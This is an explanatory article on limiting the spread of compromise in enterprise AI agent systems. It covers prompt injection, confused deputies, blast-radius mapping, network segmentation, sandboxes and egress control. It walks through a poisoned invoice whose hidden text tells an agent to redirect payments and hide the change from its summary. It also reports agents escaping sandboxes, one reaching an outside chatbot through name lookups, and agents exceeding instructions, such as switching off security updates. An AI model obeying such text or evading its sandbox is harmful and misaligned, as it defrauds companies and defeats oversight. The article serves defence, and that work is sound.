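# Limiting the spread of a compromise in enterprise systems that use AI agents

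## What a compromised AI agent can do inside a company

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort mail and pay suppliers, which requires giving them access to the relevant systems. An agent is compromised when an attacker gains full or partial control over what it does, and the attacker can then use at least some of that access. Containment means keeping the compromise from spreading. A company can put some measures in place beforehand, such as narrow permissions and barriers between systems, and take others during an incident, such as cutting off an account.

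Containment is much older than AI, and most of its methods also apply to agents. When they fall short, it is usually because of how agents work.

### The parts of an agent and one ordinary task

A hypothetical but ordinary procurement agent at a manufacturer has six parts that matter for security. The model only takes in text and produces text. The company's instructions describe the job and its limits: match invoices to purchase orders, pay anything under $5,000, and pass the rest to a person. The tools are functions that software runs when the model requests them. This agent's tools search a mailbox, look up records in the finance system, and order payments. Memory holds notes from earlier jobs. Credentials let the tools act on real services. Many of these are tokens, digital passes that work within a set scope until they expire or someone revokes them. Links to other agents let this one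 hand over part of the work, for example to an agent that manages supplier contracts.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's parts run in a loop. The model proposes an action, software executes it, and the result is added to the text that the model processes next. The order of steps is determined during the job by the model's context, which includes retrieved documents and messages from other agents, rather than fixed in advance by a programmer.

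A clerk asks the agent to process the week's invoices. Software assembles a prompt from the company's instructions, the clerk's request and a few notes from memory. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox. Software runs the search with the agent's mailbox token and adds eleven messages and their attachments to the context. The model then outputs a request for the matching purchase orders from the finance system. Ten invoices match, so the model outputs ten payment orders, and software sends them with the finance token. The eleventh invoice cites an unfamiliar contract clause, so the agent sends a question to the contracts agent and holds the payment. Finally, it writes a summary for the clerk and saves a note to memory that one supplier now bills monthly. The clerk approved none of the individual steps, because the agent is meant to carry them out without approval.

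### The same task with a poisoned invoice

Suppose one attachment also contains a line of white text on a white page. The line states that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and instructs any system that reads it to update the supplier's record, pay the outstanding balance and leave the change out of the summary. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in something an agent reads that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker only has to email an invoice and doesn't need an account at the company.

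A language model can act on a line in an attachment because it doesn't separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can eliminate this flaw because a database engine handles commands and stored data differently, and a properly built query guarantees that user input is never treated as a command. A language model receives the company's instructions, the clerk's request and the attacker's white type as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train models to give them less weight. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite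 possible that nothing will ever remove the risk entirely.

Up to this point, the model has only produced text, even if that text is a request to change the supplier's bank details. The harm starts when software executes the request with the finance token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this step tool invocation and treats it as the point where identity, permission and intent must all be consistent. Its definition rightly covers reads as well as writes, because a lookup can bring confidential prices into the context and a later email can send them outside the company. Given the same invoice, a chatbot without tools could only have produced a false summary. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes this difference as a shift from incorrect text to incorrect actions.

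A defender can therefore try to stop the model from producing the bad request, or stop the software from executing it. David C emphasizes stopping the execution more, with safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do whatever the model outputs.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" decades before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives a nearly true account of a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the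 billing records.

The compiler's code and its permission were both correct. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into misusing that authority.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy for agents. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused deputy occurs when the user lacks permission to access a target, $(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R$, but the agent has it, $(s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$, and the agent accesses the target for the user. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see everyone's salaries asks an agent for them and gets them because the agent can query the personnel database.

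The poisoned invoice doesn't quite fit this pattern, because the clerk is allowed to pay suppliers and a check on the clerk's permissions would pass. The person who wrote the white text has no authority, but doesn't appear in the permission system. Surapani and colleagues handle this by tracking both who delegated authority to whom and where the content behind a proposed action came from. The payment then fails the check on origin, even though the delegation is valid.

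David C quotes a rule based on the same principle, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A supplier has no right to issue payment orders, so an agent that reads supplier mail shouldn't be able to issue them either. But the procurement agent's whole job is to read invoices and pay them, so the company would have to separate the reading from the paying and control what passes between them.

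### How one compromise becomes several

Lateral movement is when an attacker moves from the first compromised system to others in the same organisation. On an ordinary network, the attacker might go from a laptop to a file server. The procurement agent offers other routes. It can pass the injected text to the contracts agent in a question, and its memory note can bring back the false bank details the following week, after someone has deleted the invoice. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects studies in which harmful content spread through messages that agents forwarded or summarised and through memory that they shared.

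In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reviewing agent is compromised. They built a pipeline in which one agent gathers information, another reviews the proposed action and an executor carries it out on a real database of email records. They gave it 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the set three times. Then they replaced the reviewer with a compromised routine that forged approvals. With no further safeguard, the executor carried out every unsafe task. When it also had to confirm permission independently, it carried out none of them, even though the reviewer was still compromised.

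The experimenters put the compromise in place themselves, so the 100 percent figure describes what happens after a takeover, not how often takeovers succeed. In a second test, much closer to the poisoned invoice, they planted a fake approval in a retrieved document. No unsafe action got through, even without the extra check, but the reviewing model treated the fake approval as suspicious and blocked 59 percent of the legitimate tasks. The test used one model and one style of injection, so it is weak evidence that reviewing agents resist injection in general. The result for the executor is more reliable because the check there doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement.

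A component's blast radius is the set of systems, data and actions that an attacker can reach by compromising it. For an agent, David C suggests imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to its tools. For the procurement agent, that means everything its mailbox, finance and contract permissions allow, plus whatever other agents do because of its messages. Delegation can widen the radius. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives the examples of a subordinate agent that creates a helper with broader tool access than its own and one that keeps a working token after the user has cancelled the task.

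### Three kinds of attack

In the invoice case, an outsider uses text to hijack an agent. The attacker's control is indirect and often partial, since it is limited to what the text can get the model to request. Every request still passes through the company's own software, where the company can inspect and refuse it.

An outsider can also steal the agent's credentials and use them without going through the model. A thief who copies the finance token can call the finance system from another machine, bypassing the agent's instructions and any checks in its software. The thief is then limited only by what the finance system itself enforces, such as the token's scope and expiry date. The joint guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) and five partner agencies published in May 2026, warns that thieves benefit when organisations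 leave keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Monitoring tuned to normal behaviour may also miss the theft because the thief acts under a trusted agent's name.

Attackers can also use their own AI agents against a network that has none. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes US incidents in which attackers used agents to break in and move around with familiar techniques, at greater speed and scale. Barriers inside the network help against this kind of attack, unlike checks on the company's own agents.

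Agents also sometimes exceed their instructions with no attacker involved. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls this an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. The term excludes actions caused by prompt injection, but many of the recommended measures, such as minimal access and restricted network connections, also limit what a hijacked agent can do.

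### Planning for the attack that gets through

Security engineers generally plan for some attacks to succeed, a stance they call "assume breach", partly because even a small failure rate adds up over many attempts. If a filter stops 99 percent of injections, an attacker who sends a hundred independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures, and David C points out that they can rephrase an injection in endless ways. The filter is still worth having, but it can't be the only protection between an email and the payment system.

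Zero trust is the best-known design based on this thinking. Older company networks guarded the edge and trusted whatever was inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move around freely. A zero trust system evaluates each request separately and gives no extra trust to requests from inside the network. Rose, in *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards institute NIST, describes this as a shift from protecting network segments to protecting resources such as services, accounts and workflows.

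SecurityWeek noted that this design hinders lateral movement, but that an insider with valid credentials can still reach everything those credentials allow. A hijacked agent is such an insider. Its requests come from the right machine with the right token, so a system that checks only those things will approve them. "Assume breach" therefore still applies to agents, but security depends more on limiting what each credential permits and on checking whether a particular action makes sense for the task.

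Compromised agents differ from older footholds in three ways. The first is the number of permissions a single identity holds. A company that wants an agent to handle the whole invoice process gives it access to mail, finance and contracts. ASD's ACSC and its partners also describe agents that are given much more access than they need, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it should see only those of the person asking.

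An attacker can take over an AI agent with a single sentence, whereas taking over a server usually requires a software flaw, which the vendor can patch. False notices of changed bank details have long fooled clerks too, but a clerk may find the notice odd and phone the supplier. Wording that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others.

Finally, the agencies warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs are often so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find the important entries. The agencies give no measurements, but an agent can send ten payments in the time a person takes to open the first invoice. Requiring a person to approve every payment fixes this but removes most of the reason for having the agent.

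### The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* has the broadest official backing of any treatment of these problems so far. In its notice of 1 May, CISA (2026) named six authoring agencies from five countries: itself and the National Security Agency for the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories.

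- **Privilege.** An agent holds more access than its task needs. The agencies' example is itself a procurement agent, with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the access, and approves payments under the agent's name in logs that look legitimate.
- **Design and configuration.** A customer support system checks permissions once at start-up and then relies on the stored answer. Through a compromised scheduling component, an attacker reaches account functions and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
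- **Behaviour.** An agent does something its designers did not intend, with or without an attacker. Told to maximise uptime, it might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Prompt injection belongs under this heading too.
- **Structure.** Trouble arises from the connections between agents, as when one passes on an invented result and the next accepts it as fact.
- **Accountability.** Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can establish from the scattered logs which of them caused it.

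The categories overlap, and one attack can involve all five. The poisoned invoice starts as a behaviour problem, but the agent's privileges determine how much money the company loses.

The agencies' advice is stricter than how many companies talk about agents. They want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, to start small, and to assume unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Read literally, this would rule out letting the procurement agent make payments. The advice is based on expert judgement rather than data, since the scenarios behind it are illustrations without incident counts or measured effects.

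A company can apply the priority of reversibility by holding every payment to a new bank account for a day, which gives the clerk a chance to notice the changed details and cancel. The hold also delays payment by a day whenever a supplier legitimately changes banks, and it helps only when an invoice has been poisoned.

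## Mapping what each agent can reach

To measure an agent's blast radius before trying to shrink it, a company needs a map of its agents, the accounts they use and the systems those accounts can reach. Suppose a software company has an agent that answers customer support tickets. The company would draw its map in four steps.

1. List every agent, who owns it and where it runs. ASD’s ACSC and its partners recommend a trusted registry in which each agent has its own cryptographic identity. Nobody has settled what else an entry should contain. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper, asks its readers which metadata are essential.
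2. List each agent's credentials and tools. The support agent has a login for the ticket system, a service account (an account for software rather than a person) that opens the customer database, and a channel for sending refund requests to a finance agent.
3. Draw an arrow from each agent to everything it can read, change or instruct, and do the same for each account. Some arrows point at the agent. Anyone who can file a ticket can put text in front of it, so one arrow runs from the tickets to the agent.
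4. Pick a starting point, assume an attacker controls it, and follow the arrows until they lead nowhere new.

### Reachability

In mathematical terms the map is a directed graph. Let $V$ be the set of agents, accounts, data stores and services, and let $E$ contain an arrow $(u, v)$ whenever control of $u$ lets an attacker read, change or instruct $v$. The reach of a starting point $s$ is then

$$R(s) = \{v \in V : \text{a directed path leads from } s \text{ to } v\}.$$

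*SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in agents, measures blast radius on a permission graph in a similar way, following earlier work. A computer finds $R(s)$ by marking the neighbours of $s$, then their neighbours, and so on. It follows each arrow at most once, so even a map with a hundred thousand arrows is quick to search.

Drawing the right arrows is harder. Surapani and colleagues put authority and the origin of content in two separate graphs. The ticket system belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to open it and strangers write its contents. An attack can switch between the graphs at every step. For example, text in a ticket takes over the support agent (content), which then looks up a customer (authority). The support agent saves a note that a second agent reads (content), and the second agent acts with its own credentials (authority). A map of permissions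 alone would show the customer lookup but miss the path from the note to the second agent.

The formula also overstates reach in some cases. Reading a price list gives an attacker only the prices, while reading a file that contains a password also gives access to whatever that password opens. Some steps require two things at once, such as a stolen password and a network route to the machine that accepts it, and a plain arrow can't represent that requirement.

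### What attack graphs add

Network security researchers dealt with such combined conditions by building attack graphs, which connect each step of a possible attack to the conditions it needs. The early tools scaled badly because each node represented the state of the whole network, and a network described by $n$ yes-or-no facts can have up to $2^n$ states. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) report that one such tool needed about 15 minutes and 10 million edges to graph a network of ten machines with five flaws each.

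Ou and colleagues' method gives each fact a single node, and rules connect the facts. For example, if a program on a machine has a certain kind of flaw and the attacker can reach that program over the network, then the attacker can run code on the machine. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, but any one rule that applies is enough to establish a fact. With this method, the graph grows polynomially with the size of the network. They generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on a Pentium 4 with 1 GB of memory.

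*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* similarly reduces computation by explicitly assuming that no step in an attack undoes the conditions for another. With agents, this assumption errs on the side of caution, because the analysis will still count a token as usable even if it expires halfway through an attack.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents. It extends MulVAL, the tool that Ou and colleagues had built on, with facts about which agents take user input, which tools each one has, which agents pass messages and which share memory. One of its two test cases is a trip planner with three agents. An attacker slips a recommended blog into the traveller's request, the research agent visits the blog and picks up hidden text, and the last agent writes an itinerary that leads to a place the attacker chose. The tool derived the same chain from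 the facts and rules.

The researchers wrote those rules with this attack in mind, so the case shows that the method can represent such an attack but is weak evidence that it would find an unfamiliar one. Their database of model flaws is also small, with 44 records drawn from three papers and their own experiments. A company can do without the database by assuming that any agent that reads outside text can be hijacked, which is already part of the "assume breach" approach.

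### Why a permissions list understates reach

The support agent is officially allowed to read and answer tickets, look up customers and request refunds, but the company's map shows that it can reach much more.

Much of the difference comes from the service account. In the example, an engineer created it years ago for a nightly job, and the account also has access to the billing database and the code repository. The agent has no billing tool, so someone who hijacks it through text might never reach that database, but a thief who copies the account's credential would. The map should therefore have separate starting points for the agent and its account. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) rejects broad service accounts and recommends giving each agent its own scoped identity, because no one visibly decides to grant the authority an agent inherits through a shared credential.

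If an agent has a general-purpose tool, an attacker who hijacks the agent can reach as much as one who steals its credentials. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that a write blocked by the file tool still goes through the shell, the tool for running system commands. So a shell belongs on the map as an arrow to everything the user's account can access, even if the agent's other tools are restricted. Sandboxes can narrow this access if the company has set them up.

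Outside software services hold tokens too. If the company has connected a translation service to its customer database, an attacker who breaks into that service can reach the database without touching an agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that people often leave such tokens in configuration files and logs. The company may also be unable to see what the service connects to. One practitioner quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worried about third-party agents connecting to a fourth or fifth party without authorisation. The best a mapper can do is draw the outside service as a node and treat it as a possible starting point for an attack.

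Shared memory creates links between agents that no administrator granted. If one agent can write to the store and another can read from it, the first can influence the second, even though each permission is reasonable on its own. Gandhi and colleagues record these indirect links as a separate kind of fact from direct messages.

An agent's reach also includes what other agents will do at its request. The support agent can't make payments, but the finance agent pays the refunds it requests, so an attacker who controls the support agent has nearly the same power as if it could make payments itself. Li and colleagues also found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, so a helper created for a small job starts with the full set. Employees can also use an agent as a confused deputy. A healthcare professional quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* described uncleared staff getting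 patient data through an agent that a cleared colleague built.

### The support agent in dollars

The company now estimates what it would lose if an attacker abused each thing on the map. All the figures are invented.

| What the attacker reaches | Route | Loss if abused | Loss after three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | The agent's own login | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| 200,000 customer records | Service account | $4.0 million | $0.04 million |
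| Billing data | Service account | $3.0 million | 0 |
| Code | Service account | $2.0 million | 0 |
| Payments | Finance agent | $1.0 million | 0 |
| Worst case | | $10.2 million | $0.24 million |

The company replaces the shared account with one that opens only the customer database, which removes access to billing and code and lowers the worst-case loss to $5.2 million. An independent check on payments, which doesn't rely on the support agent's claim that a refund is due, lowers it by another $1.0 million. Finally, the company limits the agent to retrieving 2,000 customer records, or 1 percent of the total. If loss scales with the number of records, this reduces the loss from customer records from $4.0 million to $0.04 million.

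The cost won't fall in proportion to the number of records. The company has to pay investigators and lawyers whether it loses 2,000 records or 200,000. If $0.5 million of the $4.0 million is fixed, each record accounts for $17.50 of the rest, and losing 2,000 records costs $0.535 million. The worst case is then about $0.74 million, which is three times the proportional estimate but still a cut of 93 percent. An attacker who can choose will also take the records of the 2,000 most valuable customers. The wording of the cap also matters a great deal, because a limit of 2,000 records a day lets a patient attacker copy the whole database in 100 days.

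Adding up the rows is a simplification. The true total could be smaller because one investigation might cover several systems. It could also be larger, since an attacker might combine customer and billing data to commit more convincing fraud than either would allow alone.

### Ranking the cuts

A company rarely makes every change at once, so it needs to rank them. A simple way is to divide the loss each change removes by the effort it takes. Suppose the record cap takes 3 days of engineering, the new account 10 and the payment check 5. The cap removes $3.96 million, or $1.32 million per day. The new account removes more in total, $5.0 million, but only $0.5 million per day, and the payment check removes $0.2 million per day. The cap should come first, even if $0.5 million of the customer loss is fixed. Each control also has a yearly cost, which the days of engineering don't include.

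The scores apply only to the current map, so the company should recalculate them after each change. For example, if the finance agent also starts sending billing data to the support agent on request, replacing the shared account removes only the $2.0 million for code, because a second route to billing is still open. Removing the $3.0 million for billing requires closing both routes, so the company should score those two cuts together.

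Worst-case loss also does not account for how likely an attacker is to succeed along each route. Gandhi and colleagues include likelihood by multiplying an attack's published success rate by the agent's number of connections, which they use as a proxy for impact. Even rough dollar figures seem preferable to this count, because an agent with one link to the payment system would score below an agent with five links to help pages.

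### How maps go wrong

Some agents never get onto the list because employees install coding assistants, or write short scripts that call a model, without registering them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's finding that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI use. The vendor sells discovery tools and studied its own customers, so the fraction may not hold elsewhere.

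Canale and Soulis built a detector that looks for AI agents on Windows laptops and ran it on 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, five times each. They also tested it on "behavioural twins", programs that act exactly like an agent but talk to a service that isn't AI. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. The detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none and caught every agent in most runs. But a single scan had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an agent that worked intermittently. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would all miss such an agent about 4 percent of the time ($(2/3)^8$). The detector also missed very short-lived agents and agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment that runs within Windows. The test used a single workstation, so it is better evidence of where detection fails than of how often.

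ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't registered. Failed requests then reveal any forgotten agent that has its own key. This doesn't work for an agent that uses an employee's login, because its requests appear to come from the employee. To find those agents, the company needs evidence from the employee's laptop.

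Maps also become outdated as agents gain permissions. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of permissions that agents keep after using them, models one common pattern as $A_t = A_{t-1} \cup P_t$, where $A_t$ is the set of permissions an agent can use at step $t$ and $P_t$ is the set that step needs. The agent never loses permissions in this model, so a map omits any it gained after the map was drawn. To rebuild the current reach, the study suggests looking at active tokens, delegated credentials, cached sessions and the state of the system that makes access decisions. Access logs can also reveal errors, since a successful request that matches no arrow shows that the map is wrong. An arrow that matches no logged request may still be correct, because an attacker can use access that the agent has never used.

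Permissions gained through groups are easy to miss because they don't appear in the agent's own record. The support agent's new account might belong to a group called "support tools", which someone once added to a larger group that can read the code repository. An export of the permissions assigned directly to the account would list only the customer database. The company should check the account's effective permissions in each important system, which take all group memberships into account. It can then log in as the agent and try to open what the map shows as out of reach, starting with billing and code.

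## Separating networks and the places where agents run

The map shows what the support agent can reach but doesn't need. A company can remove some of that reach by taking away permissions. It can also make the connection impossible by blocking the traffic on the network or by running the agent's code somewhere with no route to the target. These barriers work whether the attacker has hijacked the model, broken into the machine it runs on, or sent their own AI agent to explore the network.

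### Zones and microsegments

Segmentation divides a network or a set of services into zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule allows it. Traditionally, a firewall separates a few large zones, such as the office laptops, the data centre and the systems where developers test new code. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a planning guide, calls this macrosegmentation. It is fairly simple to manage, but machines inside a zone can usually contact each other freely. Rose compares such a zone to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the checkpoint and it has no control over what they do next. The zone should therefore be as small as possible.

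Microsegmentation shrinks the zones to single workloads, applications or identities. Suppose a data centre has 200 servers in one zone. Each can contact the other 199, which makes 39,800 possible connections ($200 \times 199$). If the company splits them into 20 zones of ten, 1,800 connections remain within the zones ($200 \times 9$), which is 95 percent fewer. The rules may also allow some connections between zones. These are all direct connections, though, and an attacker who moves in several steps may still get much further.

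A rule also has to identify the two parties. Older rules use network addresses, but NIST's draft *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Application* (2023) describes a shift towards using the identities of applications and services. This suits agents well because a company may run twenty of them on the same few machines, and the platform may give each one a new address whenever it restarts. A rule tied to an address would then break or cover the wrong agent, while one tied to the support agent's cryptographic identity applies wherever that agent runs.

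When an agent requests a connection, an enforcement point holds the request while a decision point checks the agent's identity, the state of its machine and other details against the rules. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the connection based on the result.

Companies can put enforcement points in several places, and CISA expects most to need a combination:

- Firewalls and routers reuse existing equipment and can shield old machines that accept no new software, but they may see little of the application or identity behind a connection.
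- Software on each laptop or server sees more and still works when a laptop leaves the office, but someone has to install and maintain it everywhere.
- Cloud and container platforms have their own controls, which fit the applications there closely but may not carry over to another vendor.

Smaller zones take more work because more pairs of zones might need a rule. With 20 zones there are 380 ordered pairs ($20 \times 19$), and with 200 there are 39,800. A default block handles most of them, but someone has to find the exceptions and keep them current. CISA accepts larger zones where small ones would be too hard to maintain, as long as the company adds other protection and monitoring inside them.

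### From observed traffic to enforced rules

Blocking everything at once would stop a company's business, so companies usually take one application or agent at a time through a four-step rollout.

1. Observe. The company records what the agent contacts and what contacts it. CISA suggests that beginners may want to start with something easy to move and leave critical systems until they have more experience.
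2. Draft. The agent's owner turns the record into rules and removes any connection that the job doesn't require.
3. Simulate. The enforcement point lets the traffic through but raises an alert whenever a rule would have blocked it. CISA calls this permissive mode. Rose, who calls it reporting-only mode, would still block the obvious cases, such as requests from addresses that attackers are known to control.
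4. Enforce. The company turns on blocking for a pilot group, then for everyone, and keeps a way to go back.

Simulation matters because first drafts are rarely complete. Rose warns that missing knowledge most often causes a business process to fail, because the system denies a request it has too little information to approve. A 30-day observation has only about a one-in-three chance of recording a job that runs once a quarter.

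An agent's network rules are harder to derive from observed traffic because the agent chooses its steps during the job. A month of traffic shows what the agent happened to do, which may be more or less than it needs to do. If an attacker has already hijacked the agent, the traffic will also include the attacker's connections, and a tool that drafts rules automatically will allow those connections. The owner should therefore be able to justify every rule by the agent's job, not just by the traffic.

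CISA describes how three agencies started. One kept its existing data centre and separated the large environments first. It then tried finer segments on an easy candidate, using permissive mode and a pilot group. Another was moving to the cloud and built the segments in as it replaced each application. The third, which had many branch offices and remote workers, sent their connections through one central service and, once that worked, switched off direct access to each internal application. Otherwise, an attacker could have used the old route to avoid the new rules. CISA gives no figures for cost, duration or prevented attacks, so the cases are better evidence for the order of work than for any particular benefit.

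### Rules for the support agent

After these steps, the support agent from the previous section might have the following rules.

| From | To | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Ticket system | Read tickets and post replies |
| Support agent | Customer database | Look up one customer at a time |
| Support agent | Finance agent's request queue | Add a refund request |
| Support agent | Model provider, through a gateway | Send prompts and receive output |
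| Support agent | Log store | Add entries, but not read them |
| Support agent | Anything else | Nothing (block and alert) |
| Anything else | Support agent | Nothing (block and alert) |

The agent can no longer reach billing or the code repository, even if someone forgets to replace the old service account. But a basic firewall can enforce only the first two columns. The third requires a gateway that reads each request, including its method (such as reading or changing data) and path. Without that gateway, a request for the whole customer table gets through as easily as a request for one customer. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining agents' code, describes this level of detail as useful for agent network rules.

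The customer database needs its own rule to accept connections only from the support agent and a few other named services. Otherwise, a thief with a copied credential could connect from a compromised laptop. If the ticket system is an outside web service, a thief with a stolen token can use it from anywhere without going through the company's network.

### Where the agent's code runs

Network rules don't protect the machine an agent runs on. An agent with a shell can read the machine's files, change its settings and look for credentials. A sandbox is a restricted environment that separates the agent or its code from the host machine and other systems.

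Programs on a machine normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and use system calls to request files and connections from it. Process limits make the kernel block some of these calls for one program. A container also gives the program its own view of the files, processes and network. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware.

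| Method | What the agent's code shares with the host | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel and much of the installed software | A kernel flaw, or a gap in the limits |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw, or a setting that exposes too much of the host |
| gVisor | The kernel, but through a much narrower opening | A flaw in gVisor, and usually another in the host |
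| Small virtual machine | The processor and the software that simulates devices | A flaw in that software or in the processor's separation |

All four options in the table can fail. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines through misconfigurations and software bugs. The options in the lower rows still expose less to an attacker, and a kernel bug that breaks the isolation of every container on a server won't by itself break the isolation of a virtual machine.

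The relative overhead of starting an isolated environment depends on how long the job runs. *Sandlock* has a design goal of starting in under 10 milliseconds and argues that containers and virtual machines take disproportionately long to set up for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Firecracker, a widely used system for small virtual machines, starts one in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to Ghosh (2026) in *Tracekit Box*. At 200 milliseconds, startup takes four times as long as running that script but adds only about 0.03 percent to a ten-minute job.

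*Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and makes sequential file reads 20 to 40 percent slower. A model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. In a job with 20 model calls and 20 new connections, the connection delays add at most 0.1 seconds to a wait of 10 to 60 seconds, or at most 1 percent. The slower reads matter little to an agent that answers tickets but could matter a lot to a coding agent that repeatedly compiles a large project. *Sandlock* also notes compatibility problems between gVisor and some build tools.

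Sandboxes also limit what developers can do. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five sandboxes for coding agents on 23 capability tests. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The ranking matters less than the fact that even the best two failed four tests, because the same study introduces SideKernel and some of the lower-scoring sandboxes serve other purposes. A developer who runs into one of these failures may run the agent outside the sandbox and lose its protection.

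### Keeping the controls away from the agent

A sandbox around the whole agent protects the host, but not anything inside the sandbox with the agent. Li and colleagues compared coding agents with a list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found close equivalents for 11 and none for 65, and most of the missing ones were protections. They then ran thirteen experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms. The results matched their analysis for 16, refined it for 7 and changed the verdict for 2. The experiments tested whether a boundary holds, but didn't measure how often attacks succeed or how much a boundary reduces what an attacker can reach.

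In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues studied four general assistants that run in a user's own environment and can install outside extensions. They report that several protections failed, even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so an attacker who takes control at that level can also interfere with the enforcement. The researchers think established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses.

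Abdollahi and colleagues put the controls in a supervisor that runs in a separate virtual machine from the agent. The processor's hardware isolates the two machines from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no usable network or storage device of its own, so every file and network operation goes to the supervisor, which checks it against the rules, adds credentials where needed and logs it. A hijacker who controls the agent's machine, including its kernel, still has to get requests past the supervisor.

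The team tested a prototype on a development board. File-system performance fell by less than 15 percent, and network throughput fell by 51 to 70 percent compared with a connection inside a single virtual machine. An agent whose internet link is already the bottleneck would lose less throughput, and the researchers expect a limited effect on typical tasks. The design needs a recent Arm security feature, and the researchers leave versions for AMD and Intel processors to future work. Most companies can't buy this yet, but they can apply the same principle by keeping the gateway, its rules and the credentials on a machine that the agent can't log in to.

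### Controlling what leaves

Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. The strictest form is an allowlist, which blocks every address that isn't on it. For the support agent, the list might contain only the model provider and the ticket service.

Ghosh's *Tracekit Box* shows how a gateway can enforce such a list. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card, so the agent can connect only through a proxy, a program on the host that makes connections on its behalf. The proxy looks up the requested name and refuses any internal address, even one on the allowlist. It also refuses the metadata address, from which a cloud machine can often fetch its own credentials. A separate program approves and records the decision. The proxy then connects to the exact address it checked, so an attacker can't redirect the connection by changing where the name points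 after the check.

Having the proxy do name lookups, so that the agent can't make its own, removes one way around the network filter. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in name lookups, which the filter didn't cover.

If a host isn't on the list, *Tracekit Box* can hold the connection for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow it. This helps when a coding agent needs an unusual package, but the system allows up to 30 such requests a minute for each job. Nobody can carefully judge a request every two seconds, so a company should set a much lower limit or refuse unlisted hosts.

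Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed, including the one for the metadata address. Automated tests with malformed input found nine problems, which he fixed. These are a developer's tests of his own early version, and they are better evidence that the parts work as intended than of how well the system would resist a skilled attacker.

### Environments that last for one task

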